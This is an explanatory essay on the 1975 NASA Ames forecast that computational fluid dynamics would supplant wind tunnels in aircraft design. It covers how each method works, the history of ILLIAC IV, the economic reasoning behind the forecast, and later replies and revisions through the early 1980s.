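# The 1975 forecast that computers would supplant wind tunnels, and how it fared

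## How wind tunnels and computers each answer an aerodynamic question

A wind tunnel is a duct in which air blows past a fixed model, usually a small copy of an aircraft, while instruments measure the forces and pressures on it. In computational fluid dynamics (CFD), a computer calculates these forces and pressures by solving the equations of the flow on a grid of points around a virtual model. In April 1975, Dean Chapman, Hans Mark and Melvin Pirtle of NASA's Ames Research Center argued in "Computers vs. Wind Tunnels for Aerodynamic Flow Simulations" that simulation would replace wind tunnels in aerodynamic design. Designers now rely on simulation far more than they did then, but they still test in wind tunnels.

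### What a tunnel test measures

Air exerts three forces on an aircraft (lift, drag and a side force) and three turning moments (pitch, roll and yaw). Drag in cruise largely determines how much fuel the aircraft burns. How slowly it can safely land depends on the greatest lift the wing can produce before it stalls, which happens when the flow breaks away from the wing's upper surface and lift drops. The moments, and the way they change when a rudder, elevator or aileron moves, determine whether a pilot can control the aircraft. According to course notes from Virginia Tech, structural engineers also need the loads, and the people who build flight control systems and simulators need a mathematical model of all these forces.

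The mathematical model requires the most data. Engineers count in data points, each of which is the set of forces on one configuration (a particular shape of the aircraft or of part of it) at one speed, attitude and control setting. Combining six speeds, twenty angles of attack, five yaw angles and ten control settings gives 6,000 data points for a single configuration.

*Wind Tunnel Testing*, a university textbook chapter from Embry-Riddle, describes how engineers run a test. They build a model with the same proportions as the aircraft and mount it either on struts or on a sting, a stiff rod that enters from behind. The mount connects to a balance, an instrument whose strain gauges measure all six forces and moments. Engineers calibrate the balance beforehand with known weights. With the wind off, they move the model through every attitude and record its weight at each one, to subtract later.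 Then they start the wind and pitch the model through a range of angles, often on a programmed schedule, turn it in yaw, reset a flap and repeat. Small holes in the surface, or a paint that glows according to the local pressure, show how the load spreads over the wing.

Nobody wants the lift of a model in newtons, so the engineers convert it into a coefficient,

$$C_L = \frac{L}{\tfrac{1}{2}\rho V^2 S}$$

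where $L$ is the lift, $\rho$ the density of the air, $V$ its speed and $S$ the wing area. For a given shape and attitude the coefficient depends mainly on two ratios. One is the Mach number, the speed of the flow divided by the speed of sound. The other is the Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous effects in the flow. If the model and the aircraft agree on both, the model's coefficients hold for the aircraft too. All model testing rests on this, and in an ordinary tunnel the two ratios almost never both agree.

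### Where the tunnel goes wrong

The Reynolds number is

$$Re = \frac{\rho V L}{\mu}$$

where $L$ is now a length, for a wing usually its chord (the distance from front edge to back edge), and $\mu$ is the viscosity of the air. Take a wing with a span of 36 m and an average chord of 4 m, about the size of a short-haul airliner's, coming in to land at 70 m/s. Air near the ground has a density of about 1.225 kg/m³ and a viscosity of about 1.79 × 10⁻⁵ kg/(m·s), which gives a Reynolds number of about 19 million. Now put a 1/30-scale model of that wing in Embry-Riddle's own tunnel, whose test section is 1.83 m wide and whose top speed is 128 m/s. The chord shrinks to 13 cm, and even at full speed the Reynolds number is only about 1.2 million.

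Reaching a Reynolds number of 19 million by speed alone would require air to pass the model at 2,100 m/s, about six times the speed of sound, and the flow would then be nothing like that around a landing aircraft. Embry-Riddle calls this the conflict between Reynolds and Mach numbers. Some tunnels avoid it by raising the pressure of the gas or by using very cold nitrogen, which is denser and less viscous than air at room temperature. The American government's Variable Density Tunnel was running at up to 20 atmospheres in the 1920s. Most high-speed tunnels match the Mach number, accept a low Reynolds number and correct the results for it.

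The correction matters because the Reynolds number affects where the boundary layer, the thin sheet of air next to the surface that friction slows down, turns from smooth to turbulent and where it separates from the wing. Drag and stall, two of the things the designer most wants to know, depend on these locations.

The walls cause trouble of another kind. In free air the flow can spread around an aircraft, and in a duct it cannot, so it speeds up. Embry-Riddle advises keeping the model's frontal area below about 5% of the test section's, and its span below about 0.7 of the width. (The 1/30 model above, with a span of 1.2 m, just fits.) Walls also change the direction of the air that meets a lifting wing. The shift in angle is

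$$\Delta\alpha = \delta\,\frac{S}{A}\,C_L$$

where $A$ is the cross-section of the tunnel and $\delta$ a factor that depends on its shape and on the model. The wing therefore meets the air at a slightly steeper angle than the engineers set, and the balance shows too much lift. For small models the correction is simple, but once the span approaches 0.8 of the width the simple formula stops working, and the usual advice is to build a smaller model, which lowers the Reynolds number further.

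The struts that support the model have drag of their own and also disturb the flow around it. Engineers remove their effect by making three runs. They test the model upright, then upside down, then upside down again with a dummy copy of the struts attached on the other side. Subtracting the second reading from the third gives the effect of the struts, which they then subtract from the first reading. The method assumes that the effects simply add up. Embry-Riddle finds that it works well for wings at low angles of attack, so its accuracy is in doubt as a wing approaches stall.

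### How a computer does the same job

Raj, in *Effectiveness of CFD for Aircraft Design*, breaks a flow calculation into four parts: equations, grid, algorithm and output.

The equations come from three principles, as Barlow, Rae and Pope (1999), in *Low-Speed Wind Tunnel Testing*, set out: mass is conserved, force equals mass times acceleration, and energy is conserved. Add the observation that friction within air is proportional to the rate at which the air deforms, and the result is the Navier–Stokes equations, the equations of motion of a viscous fluid. For air at low speed the force equation reads

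$$\rho\left(\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}}{\partial t} + \mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla\mathbf{u}\right) = -\nabla p + \mu\nabla^2\mathbf{u}$$

with the acceleration of a parcel of air on the left, and the push of pressure and the drag of viscosity on the right. The term $\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla\mathbf{u}$ multiplies the velocity by its own rate of change. It makes the equation nonlinear, so that two solutions do not add up to a third, and it is why nobody can solve the equation with pen and paper for a shape as complicated as an aircraft.

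A computer cannot calculate a flow at every point in space, so the engineer fills the space around the virtual aircraft with a grid and replaces each rate of change in the flow equations with a difference between neighbouring grid points. This turns the equations into a very large set of arithmetic relations. An algorithm, typically starting from a crude guess, adjusts the density, pressure and velocity at every grid point until the relations hold closely enough. The program then adds up the pressure and friction over the aircraft's surface to get lift, drag and moments. Each calculation gives one data point, so a new angle of attack needs a new calculation.

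A computer simulation need not include walls or struts, and the engineer can enter the Reynolds number of the full-size aircraft, but it has other sources of error. A grid that is too coarse misses small features, sometimes without any obvious sign. Raj describes a simulation of the F-22 fighter in which engineers used a fairly coarse grid on the tail fins to save computing time. The calculated pressure fluctuations were far too low. A finer grid that captured the small rounded front edge of the fin made them agree with the tunnel measurements. Raj notes that without those measurements, it is nearly impossible to tell how good such a solution is.

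### The ladder of equations

For decades no computer could solve anything close to the full equations for an aircraft, so engineers solved simplified ones and adopted more complete ones as computers improved. Raj gives rough dates for these steps.

Linear potential methods reached aircraft design in the 1960s. They assume that air has no viscosity and that parcels of air do not spin, so one quantity, the potential, describes the whole velocity field. At low speed the potential obeys Laplace's equation, $\nabla^2\phi = 0$. Because this equation is linear, a program can divide the aircraft's surface into panels, assign an elementary flow to each, and solve for the flow strengths that keep air from passing through the surface. It needs no grid in the surrounding air. These codes run in seconds or minutes, and engineers still use them widely. They estimate lift and loads well as long as the flow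 stays attached to the surface, but they cannot predict friction drag, stall or shock waves.

Shock waves are a serious omission, because airliners cruise close to the speed of sound, where pockets of supersonic flow form over the wing and end in a shock, an abrupt jump in pressure. Nonlinear potential methods, which entered design in the 1970s, can represent these shocks, but they need a grid that fills the space around the aircraft. In that decade, building such a grid for anything much more complicated than a wing and fuselage was itself a research problem. The methods still exclude spinning air, so they handle strong shocks and large vortices badly. They were of little use to fighter designers, whose aircraft depend on vortices from the front edge of the wing.

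The Euler equations, in use from the early 1980s, drop the potential assumption and leave out only viscosity. Wakes and the vortices from sharp edges therefore appear in the solution without engineers having to specify them, but the computer must solve five coupled equations at each point instead of one. By the 1990s this was practical on a large scale, and engineers ran nearly 370 Euler calculations for the loads on the F-22, over six Mach numbers and a range of angles and control settings. But without viscosity, the calculated flow has no skin friction and does not separate from smooth surfaces, so the equations cannot be used to predict total drag or ordinary stall.

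RANS (Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes) added viscosity to the calculations. It computes the average flow and uses an approximate formula for all the turbulence. RANS is the standard tool today, but it became routine in aircraft design only in the 1990s, partly because it needs a very fine grid close to the surface. One calculation for the Joint Strike Fighter used 27 million grid points.

Two other methods simulate turbulence in more detail. Large eddy simulation (LES) follows the large eddies as they move and models only the small ones. Direct numerical simulation resolves every eddy and leaves out nothing that matters for an aircraft. In 2024, Raj classed both as not yet in widespread use.

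### Why turbulence is the hard part

The flow next to most of an airliner's wing is turbulent, with eddies ranging from about the thickness of the boundary layer down to a small fraction of a millimetre. The eddies carry fast air towards the surface and slow air away from it. This mixing raises friction but also helps the flow stay attached, so a calculation that left out the eddies would get both the drag and the stall wrong. Resolving every eddy is impractical because the number of unknowns rises steeply with the Reynolds number, to about 10¹⁸ in flight according to the lecture slides *The great, unsolved problem of turbulence and the need for wind tunnels* (2014).

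RANS gets round this by averaging. It splits each velocity into a mean and a fluctuation, $u = \bar{u} + u'$, and averages the equations over time. The fluctuations average to zero, but their products do not, so the nonlinear term leaves behind quantities such as $-\rho\,\overline{u'v'}$, which behave like extra stresses in the air. In three dimensions there are six of these stresses, and averaging supplies no new equations for finding them. A turbulence model, which is an approximate and partly empirical formula, estimates them from the average flow. Its constants come largely from earlier measurements, so even a pure RANS calculation depends partly on experiment.

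How much the choice of formula matters depends on the flow. Rizzi (2023), in *Whither CFD and Aircraft Aerodynamic Design?*, judges that RANS predicts forces and moments adequately in steady cruise, when the boundary layer stays attached, and becomes less reliable as the wing nears maximum lift. Raj reports a test in which engineers simulated a tailless combat drone with one code and several turbulence models, then compared the results with tunnel data at a Reynolds number of 1.6 million. Above an angle of attack of about 15 degrees, the predicted lifts disagreed with each other and with the tunnel. The pitching moments disagreed at every angle. The simulations and the tunnel test used the same Reynolds number, so scale cannot explain the gap between them. Only the turbulence model changed from run to run, so it must account for the spread among the predictions.

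The two methods therefore have different weaknesses. A wind tunnel needs no turbulence model because real air forms its own eddies, but in the example above those eddies form at a Reynolds number of 1.2 million, and the designer wants those at 19 million. A computer can simulate the flow at 19 million, but it has to approximate the eddies with a formula.

### Von Neumann's argument

The idea that these are two ways of doing one job is older than any practical flow simulation. The mathematician John von Neumann, one of the designers of the early digital computers, put it forward in a series of talks in 1946, which Winkler, Chalmers and colleagues (1987), in *A Numerical Laboratory*, quote. His starting point was that the equations of fluid motion were not in doubt. Scientists nevertheless ran expensive and difficult flow experiments, and the reason was that they could not solve the equations.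 The purpose of such an experiment, he wrote, was "to replace a computation from an unquestioned theory by direct measurements". On this view wind tunnels served, at least in large part, as "computing devices of the so-called analogy type". (Another printing of the passage has only "at least in part", so how far he meant to go is a little uncertain.)

An analogue computer solves a problem by running a physical process that obeys the same equations. The historian Galison places wind tunnels in the same tradition, along with the basins in which naval engineers tow model ships.

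The argument is strong when the computer solves equations that are not in doubt. Direct numerical simulation does this, but RANS relies on a turbulence model, which experiments still have to check. In 1946, whether computers could solve those equations directly depended on how large the machines might one day become. Von Neumann's description put the wind tunnel in competition with other computing devices. If a tunnel is a computing device, others can beat it on speed, price and accuracy, and a digital machine that keeps getting faster should eventually do so.

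## The April 1975 forecast and its reasoning

In April 1975, twenty-nine years after von Neumann's talks, Chapman, Mark and Pirtle forecast when computers would supplant wind tunnels. Their article began on page 22 of *Astronautics & Aeronautics*, a magazine of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Its title uses "Aerodynamic Flow Simulations" for both tunnel tests and calculations, much as von Neumann had treated both as ways of computing.

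### What the authors forecast

Raj (2020), in the lecture slides *Evolution of Applied Computational Aerodynamics*, quotes two abridged passages of the article. In one, the authors wrote that within a decade computers "should begin to supplant wind tunnels" in aerodynamic design and testing. In the other, they wrote that to "displace wind tunnels as the principal source of flow simulations for aircraft design", computers would have to run about 10⁴ times as fast as ILLIAC IV, a supercomputer at Ames. They expected such machines "in the mid-1980s, or somewhat later". Raj's cuts may have removed qualifications.

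"Supplant" and "displace" both mean taking the tunnel's place, so the authors were forecasting more than a useful aid to testing. But they hedged. They wrote only that computers would "begin" to supplant tunnels within the decade, and a firm that dropped a few weeks of testing in 1985 would arguably satisfy that. "Principal source" leaves room for tunnels to supply a minority of the data. The date in the second passage is for the computer's arrival, and the displacement might have followed some years later.

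The forecast covers aircraft design and related testing. Neither passage mentions tunnels used for basic research on turbulence or other flows, and neither contains a forecast that any tunnel would close.

Later accounts of the debate tend to use stronger language. Kraft, in *After 40 Years Why Hasn't the Computer Replaced the Wind Tunnel?*, written in 2010 at an Air Force centre that runs large tunnels, refers to decades of promises to eliminate the need for test facilities. Anyone who judges the 1975 article by that standard is judging a bolder forecast than the one in Raj's excerpts. (Kraft traces the first serious round of the debate to a lecture that Chapman gave in 1979, four years after the article.)

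### The authors and their computer

Hans Mark, a physicist who had worked at Berkeley and at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, directed Ames from February 1969 to August 1977. In the introduction to Bugos's *Atmosphere of Freedom* (2014), the official history of Ames, Lewis Braxton describes him as a technical leader but an outsider, who encouraged the centre to collaborate with organisations beyond NASA.

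The other two authors ran the parts of Ames that the forecast concerned most. According to Brennek's research notes, *ILLIAC IV at NASA Ames Research Center, 1972-1981*, which rely mainly on Bugos and a 1982 book about the computer, Dean Chapman headed the Thermo- and Gas-Dynamics Division. From 1969 it included a computational fluid dynamics branch under Harvard Lomax. Melvin Pirtle directed the Institute for Advanced Computation, which NASA and the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, set up in 1971 to operate ILLIAC IV.

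The forecast used that computer as its unit of measurement. Daniel Slotnick of the University of Illinois conceived it in 1965 and 1966. His design had 256 processors, in four groups of 64, when most computers had one. All 256 carried out the same instruction at the same moment on different numbers, which suits a flow calculation because the program repeats the same arithmetic at every grid point. Slotnick aimed for a billion operations per second, but the cost rose from $8 million to about $31 million, and the manufacturer, Burroughs, built only one of the four groups.

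The machine that Ames received was designed to do about 250 million operations per second, and 10⁴ times that is 2.5 trillion. Computers seldom sustain their design speed on real problems, however, and if the forecast was based on a lower working speed, its target was proportionally lower. Raj's excerpts do not make clear which speed was meant.

ILLIAC IV was supposed to stay in Illinois. In January 1970 the student newspaper there reported that the Defense Department would use two-thirds of its computing time, and protests followed. In August a bomb aimed at an Army mathematics centre at the University of Wisconsin killed a physicist. The physicist Edward Teller told Mark that the computer might be available, and Mark sent Chapman and Loren Bright, the Ames director of research support, to negotiate with ARPA. The agency chose Ames in January 1971.

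Burroughs delivered the machine in April 1972. For more than three years it was down almost all of the time, and when it ran it made arithmetic errors without warning. According to a description Brennek quotes, some programmers divided the processors into three sections of 21, ran the same problem on each, and accepted any intermediate result on which two sections agreed. If no two agreed, the program went back to its last saved state and tried again, sometimes dozens of times. In June 1975 Ames began a concerted effort to replace faulty circuit boards and connectors and to correct the logic, and in November it declared the computer operational.

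When the article came out, the computer it used as a benchmark for future machines was still seven months from regular service. That computer had taken about ten years to get from conception to that point. On the same schedule, a machine for the mid-1980s would already have had to be in design.

### What aerodynamic programs could do in 1975

The programs were further along than the computer. Raj dates the start of nonlinear potential methods, which ignore viscosity but can represent shock waves, to a 1970 paper by Earll Murman and Julian Cole. They calculated the flow over a two-dimensional wing section on a grid of 74 by 41 points, about 3,000 in all. The calculation took 400 passes over the grid and 30 minutes on an IBM 360/44. The shocks appeared in the solution without anyone having to specify their locations.

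Five years later, Bailey and Ballhaus of Ames were calculating flow near the speed of sound over whole wings and over wings joined to a fuselage, and their calculated pressures agreed well with measurements. They published this work in NASA's *Aerodynamic Analyses Requiring Advanced Computers* (1975), the proceedings of a conference held at Langley Research Center in Virginia on 4 to 6 March 1975, a month before the article appeared. The proceedings run to more than 1,300 pages, and the conference shows that people well beyond Chapman's division believed aerodynamics needed bigger computers. Its stated subject, though, was recent theoretical research on flow problems that needed advanced computers, not the replacement of wind tunnels.

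Antony Jameson and David Caughey's program FLO 22, which came out the following year, calculated the flow over a swept wing on a grid of 192 by 24 by 32 cells. Each run took 85 minutes on a CDC 6600, a leading scientific computer of the 1960s. At that rate, the 6,000 data points for one configuration in the earlier example would have taken 354 days of continuous computing. The results would have covered a wing without a fuselage, in air without friction.

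Engineers had two ways to account for some of the friction that the calculation left out. They could thicken the wing in the program by the distance the boundary layer pushes the outer flow away from the surface, then calculate again. Or they could keep the shape and let a little air flow out through the calculated surface, which has the same effect on the outer flow and doesn't require a new grid. Both methods treat the boundary layer as a thin correction, so they fail when it separates, as it does near stall.

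RANS, which does handle viscous flow, was still a research subject. George Deiwert of Ames had simulated flow over a wing section near the speed of sound at high Reynolds number in 1974, and others had worked on shocks striking a turbulent boundary layer. Raj writes that the field was very active during the decade but had few practical applications, and he quotes Chapman calling RANS "a more youthful stage of development". ILLIAC IV later handled three-dimensional RANS grids of at most 88 by 40 by 48 points, or about 169,000.

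These running times help to settle which equations the authors had in mind. *Fluid dynamics applications of the Illiac IV computer* (MacCormack and Stevens, 1976) reports that ILLIAC IV had about ten times the power of conventional computers. A machine 10⁴ times faster than ILLIAC IV would be about 10⁵ times as fast as a conventional one, and could finish the 354 days of FLO 22 runs in roughly five minutes. Designers did not need that much speed for potential flow, so the requirement makes sense only if the authors expected them to calculate viscous flow, with RANS or something more complete.

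### How the argument reaches a date

Raj's excerpts include the forecast and the computer speed it required, but not the reasoning that connects them. The reasoning here follows the general case that NASA engineers made for computational aerodynamics in the 1970s and 1980s, and the 1975 article may have presented it differently.

The economic part rests on two trends. New aircraft were more complicated and flew over a wider range of speeds and heights, so each one needed more tunnel hours than the last, and the price of an hour was climbing as well. Meanwhile the cost of simulating a given flow was falling, because computers gave more arithmetic for the money and because better algorithms needed less arithmetic to reach the same answer. Suppose that a data point from the tunnel costs $k_0$ now and grows dearer at a rate $r$ per year, while a computed one costs $c_0$ and gets cheaper at a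 rate $g$. The two costs are equal after

$$t^* = \frac{\ln(c_0/k_0)}{g + r}$$

years. To take invented figures, let a computed data point cost 1,000 times as much as a measured one, let computing costs fall tenfold every five years, and let tunnel costs rise by 5% a year. The curves then cross after about 13.6 years. If the computed point had cost 10,000 times as much at the start, the crossing would come after about 18 years. An error of a factor of ten in the starting gap therefore moves the date by less than five years. This is what makes such extrapolations persuasive: as long as the trends hold, the forecaster hardly needs to know where things stand today.

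The second argument is that computers will eventually be more accurate than wind tunnels as well as cheaper. Testing at a higher Reynolds number usually requires a different and more expensive tunnel, whereas a faster computer can solve more complete equations on finer grids. On this reasoning, tunnels stay about as accurate as they are while computers improve every year.

To reach 10⁴ times the speed of ILLIAC IV by 1985, computers would have had to become 2.5 times faster every year for ten years, which means doubling in speed every nine months. If "somewhat later" meant 1990, the factor would be about 1.85 a year, with a doubling every 13 or 14 months. Raj reproduces a chart of computer speed and cost from 1950 to 1975 and calls the improvement phenomenal, so the authors were extrapolating from 25 years of steep growth. But they started from ILLIAC IV, which was already well ahead of ordinary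 computers, so the trend had to continue from that higher level.

Kraft gives the rule that doubling the resolution of a three-dimensional flow takes 16 times the computing power, because it requires twice as many points in each of three directions and twice as many time steps. By that rule, a computer 10⁴ times faster could use a grid ten times finer in every direction with the same running time. The grid of 88 by 40 by 48 points would become one of 880 by 400 by 480, about 169 million points, but the computer would produce no more answers in a day than before. With a grid only five times finer, each calculation would take 625 times as much computing, and the computer could produce just 16 times as many data points in a day as before. A computer that is to be a designer's principal source of data has to supply both quality and quantity, so the extra speed has to be divided between them.

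The extrapolation is weak because the cost of computing "a given flow" falls steadily only if the calculation stays the same. If designers need a grid twice as fine, the cost rises by a factor of 16, which delays the crossing in the example by more than five years. Moving from potential flow to RANS delays it again. A finer grid also does not reduce the error of a turbulence model, and methods that rely less on such models cost far more per data point. Whether the curves cross on time therefore depends on how complete a calculation designers turn out to need, which cannot be inferred from trends in computer prices or tunnel costs.

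Some people at Ames described the computer's role in less competitive terms. MacCormack, who was Lomax's deputy, and Stevens listed three uses for ILLIAC IV in fluid dynamics: experimental tasks that a computer could simulate more cheaply, flows that no experiment could reproduce, and work that combined computer and experimental simulations. Only the first would take work away from wind tunnels. Their two detailed examples, the flow around the space shuttle and a separated, turbulent flow past a thick wing section near the speed of sound, were far from the routine testing of an airliner wing.

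### What Ames stood to gain

The authors had a stake in the forecast. When Chapman and Bright negotiated for ILLIAC IV, they promised ARPA that Ames would "get the Illiac to work and prove the concept of parallel processing", and would earn a return on ARPA's $31 million by finding uses for it in fluid dynamics. Four years later the computer was still not in regular service. The article helped to justify the purchase by presenting computers as the future of aircraft design and measuring future computers in multiples of ILLIAC IV.

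The 1975 article also made a case for the next computer. ILLIAC IV was 10⁴ times too slow by the article's estimate, and Ames had to share it. According to a 1976 article quoted by Brennek, aerodynamic work by Ames users took about 20% of the operating time, with the rest going to other groups. ARPA's cost-sharing agreement ended in June 1979, and the institute's staff then fell from about 115 to about 85. A laboratory in this position would want a much faster machine with its own funding, mainly for aerodynamics, and Ames did later get a NASA supercomputing programme. The 1975 article gave a required speed, a date and a large industrial benefit, which a request for such a machine would need.

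However, Ames was a wind-tunnel laboratory and had more to lose than most if tunnels fell out of use. Braxton still credits it with the world's greatest collection of wind tunnels. Mark was responsible for the tunnels as well as the computers, and he put his name to a forecast that, if correct, would make part of his own centre less important. That is some evidence that he believed it, although a director who expects tunnels to decline has good reason to secure the successor technology early.

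Raj, who was finishing a doctorate in computational aerodynamics in 1975 and joined Lockheed in 1979, offers a simpler explanation. He calls the period one of "irrational exuberance" and writes that the field was "caught up in the euphoria of our promising accomplishments". He was writing in hindsight, but his account fits the pace of events. Within five years programs had gone from a two-dimensional wing section to wings with fuselages, and anyone watching closely could easily have expected the next steps to come as fast. Enthusiasm and institutional interest both favored the forecast, and the record does not show how much each contributed. Neither makes the forecast wrong, and the people who had both also knew the most about the computers and the programs.

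### The forecast as five claims

The forecast is easier to check in parts because some of its predictions could prove right and others wrong. The authors stated claims 1, 4 and 5, at least in outline. Claim 2 comes from their general economic case, and claim 3 follows from the speed they asked for.

1. Computers about 10⁴ times as fast as ILLIAC IV would be available in the mid-1980s or somewhat later.
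2. The cost of simulating a given flow would go on falling while the cost of tunnel testing rose, until simulation was the cheaper way to get a data point.
3. At that speed, programs would calculate viscous flow around whole aircraft, with RANS or more complete equations, and accurately enough for design.
4. By about 1985, computers would begin to take over work that wind tunnels did in aerodynamic design and testing.
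5. Once computers were fast enough, they would displace tunnels as the principal source of flow simulations for aircraft design.

Checking claim 1 requires only a record of computer speeds and a choice between ILLIAC IV's design speed and its working speed. Claim 4 is the easiest to satisfy, because it would count as a beginning if firms stopped running just one kind of test.

Claim 5 is the one people remember, and whether it came true depends heavily on what one counts. A design team might calculate the flow around a hundred candidate wings and build tunnel models of five, which would make computers the principal source of comparisons between configurations. If the team then measured thousands of data points on the last model, to cover every speed, attitude and control setting, the tunnel would still be the principal source of data points. The number of wings tested and the tunnel hours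 per aircraft can therefore move in opposite directions, and a verdict on the claim has to consider both.

The wording also leaves a gap between claims 1 and 5. The authors wrote that computers "must reach" a certain speed to displace tunnels, which makes speed a necessary condition. To forecast displacement, they had to assume that speed was also close to sufficient, and that accurate turbulence models, usable grids and designers' trust would arrive along with the hardware. Kraft raised this objection 35 years later, arguing that even far faster computers are necessary for the change but not sufficient.

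## Replies and revised forecasts, 1976 to 1987

Published replies to the 1975 article had appeared by 1977, two years before the Chapman lecture to which Kraft traces the debate. Haines (1977), in *Computers and wind tunnels*, cited the article and urged designers to use the two methods together. Haines worked for the Aircraft Research Association, a British organisation with its own transonic wind tunnel. In the paper, a lecture in memory of the aerodynamicist Dietrich Küchemann, he accepted that methods for calculating flow near the speed of sound had improved dramatically in ten years. But he argued that every theory and every experiment has shortcomings, and that a designer who uses both can make up for some of them.

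Haines also wrote that computers "will never completely replace the wind tunnel". The 1975 forecast left tunnels a minority share of the work, so it and his claim could both have been right. He presented the "never" as a belief. His argument about limitations and deficiencies is a good reason to use both methods while both have serious faults, but it doesn't show that the computer's faults will last.

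### The 1977 summer study

*Integrating Wind Tunnels and Computers* (Marschner and Young, 1977) describes a longer study, which the Air Force funded the same summer. Eleven university teachers and one test engineer spent ten weeks at the University of Tennessee Space Institute. The institute worked closely with the Arnold Engineering Development Center, the Air Force's main site for wind tunnels and engine test cells, and the engineer came from the firm that operated the center. The group read the literature and questioned speakers from aircraft makers, computer manufacturers and NASA's Ames Research Center, but did no experiments or calculations. Hans Liepmann of Caltech, who chaired the steering committee, described the subject as "a field of strongly held and divergent opinions". Aircraft makers disagreed about how useful CFD was, and firms whose managers had a background in experiments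 tended to discount it.

The group concluded that, for the foreseeable future, computers would take a larger part in design but would supplement wind tunnels. The members thought CFD was unlikely ever to replace tunnel experiments entirely, because aerodynamic phenomena were too complex to represent digitally.

That reason is weak as it stands. In their second volume, Marschner and Young call the wind tunnel the best analogue simulator of the Navier–Stokes equations, close to von Neumann's view of 1946. On that view, complexity only determines how much computing a calculation requires, and the question is how much that is.

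The group also criticized the accuracy of wind tunnels. Engineers measure drag in counts, where one count is 0.0001 in the drag coefficient (drag divided by the same quantity that lift is divided by in the lift coefficient), and customers often asked for results accurate to one count. Tunnels could hold their settings and repeat a reading that precisely, but the group judged that their simulation of free flight was about ten times less accurate. To apply model results to the aircraft, engineers corrected for the walls, the supports, the direction of the air, the low Reynolds number and the missing engines, and these corrections could add up to about 50 counts. Some corrections came to 20 percent of the measured value, and most rested on past data and the experience of the person running the test.

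Marschner and Young blame part of this on incentives. Test directors and Air Force project officers judged a tunnel by its data points per hour or per dollar, so work on airflow quality struggled to get money or priority. The group wanted the Air Force to correct known flow irregularities in its production tunnels and to keep a few good tunnels for basic research, free of production targets. These would be used mainly to study turbulence, because the group thought poor understanding of turbulent flow was holding CFD back.

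Several of their recommendations combined the two methods. One was the adaptive wall. Instruments measure the flow near the tunnel's walls while a computer calculates the flow farther out as if the walls were not there. When the measurements and calculations disagree, machinery reshapes the walls, and the cycle repeats until they agree and the model behaves as it would in open air. Another was to put terminals in the control room, linked to the aircraft designer's computer, so that engineers could compare calculation with measurement during a test and spend their tunnel hours only on the conditions that mattered.

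The group accepted the premise that each new aircraft needed more tunnel hours than the last. Marschner and Young write that if the trend continued, the next generation would never be ready in time to be useful. But they also estimated that tunnel tests accounted for only about 2 percent of a typical aircraft's research and development cost, which limits how much money a designer could save by giving up the tunnel. This estimate became central to the argument six years later.

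### Chapman's 1979 lecture and the price of turbulence

In his 1979 lecture, Chapman discussed how much computing a calculation needs if it resolves turbulent eddies instead of leaving them all to a turbulence model. The growth in computing with Reynolds number follows from textbook formulas for a flat plate.

Let $L$ be the length of the plate, with $V$, $\rho$ and $\mu$ as in the formula for the Reynolds number. The smallest eddies that matter for friction lie next to the surface, and their size is a roughly fixed multiple of a viscous length

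$$\ell = \frac{\mu}{\rho u_\tau}, \qquad u_\tau = V\sqrt{c_f/2}$$

where $c_f$ is the friction coefficient, which measures how hard the air drags on the surface. An old and convenient approximation is that $c_f$ falls as $Re^{-1/5}$. The number of viscous lengths along the plate is then

$$\frac{L}{\ell} = Re\sqrt{c_f/2} \;\propto\; Re^{0.9}$$

A grid that resolves these eddies needs points spaced a fixed number of viscous lengths apart in both directions along the surface. The layer the eddies occupy is also a fixed number of viscous lengths thick, so the number of points through it does not change with $Re$. The number of near-wall grid points therefore grows as $Re^{0.9} \times Re^{0.9} = Re^{1.8}$.

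Farther from the surface, the important eddies are about as large as the boundary layer's thickness, which is proportional to $L\,Re^{-1/5}$. By the same counting, the number of outer grid points grows only as $Re^{0.4}$. A tenfold rise in Reynolds number multiplies the outer grid points by about 2.5 and the near-wall grid points by about 63. The time step has to shrink along with the spacing near the wall, so the number of calculations grows as $Re^{2.7}$, or about 500 times for a tenfold rise.

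For the airliner wing in the first section, simulating the real wing at a Reynolds number of 19 million would take about 144 times as many near-wall points and about 1,700 times as much arithmetic as simulating the 1/30-scale model at 1.2 million. A computer 10⁴ times as fast, the improvement the 1975 authors had asked for, would raise the highest feasible Reynolds number by a factor of about 30. RANS avoids most of this growth because the average flow changes slowly along a wing, so the spacing between points has to shrink mainly in the direction away from the surface.

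Given the two exponents, one compromise is to model the thin layer at the wall and resolve only the larger eddies outside it. In 2012 Haecheon Choi and Parviz Moin revised Chapman's estimates with more accurate formulas for boundary layers at high Reynolds number, and found that this compromise needs more grid points than he had estimated. Their exponent near the wall is 13/7, or about 1.86, so a tenfold rise in Reynolds number multiplies the near-wall grid by 72. Away from the wall their exponent is 1, so the same rise multiplies the outer grid by 10, compared with 2.5 in Chapman's estimate.

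The outer exponent changes so much because of the flow near the front of the wing. The boundary layer starts out very thin and thickens downstream, and its eddies are small where it is thin. As the Reynolds number rises, the flow turns turbulent closer to the front edge, where the layer is thinnest. A calculation based on one typical thickness leaves this out, while adding up the grid points strip by strip along the plate includes it and gives a total proportional to $Re$.

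### Ames changes its wording

In *Computational Aerodynamics and Design*, a 1982 NASA memorandum, Ballhaus wrote that nobody expected computation to replace tunnel testing completely in the foreseeable future, and that their roles were complementary. But Ballhaus, who had worked on the wing-and-fuselage calculations of 1975, thought that computational methods were advancing at a revolutionary rate and tunnel techniques at an evolutionary one.

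The change at Ames was less sharp than these two documents suggest. MacCormack and Stevens had already described a mixture of roles for ILLIAC IV in 1976. The article and the memorandum also give their authors' views, which may not have been agency policy.

Ballhaus also kept the reasoning behind the forecast. He attributed the faults of simulations mainly to a shortage of computer power, and wrote that a powerful enough machine could simulate the relevant physical phenomena accurately. If he was right, wind tunnels and simulations would complement each other only until such a machine existed. Haines and the Tennessee group had also called the two methods complementary, but expected them to remain so more or less indefinitely.

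The memorandum also recorded how far aircraft makers had adopted CFD, using a scale suggested by Pierre Perrier of the French firm Dassault. At the bottom, designers do not use CFD and refine their aircraft by repeated tunnel tests. At the top, which is close to the 1975 forecast, simulation is the principal tool from preliminary through detailed design, and the tunnel serves as a check at a few points. All the major airframe makers had left the bottom by 1982, but Ballhaus called use at the top very rare and usually confined to modest changes to an aircraft that engineers had already tested extensively. One example was the Dassault Falcon 50, a business jet that got a new computer-optimised wing after one low-speed and two high-speed series of tunnel tests.

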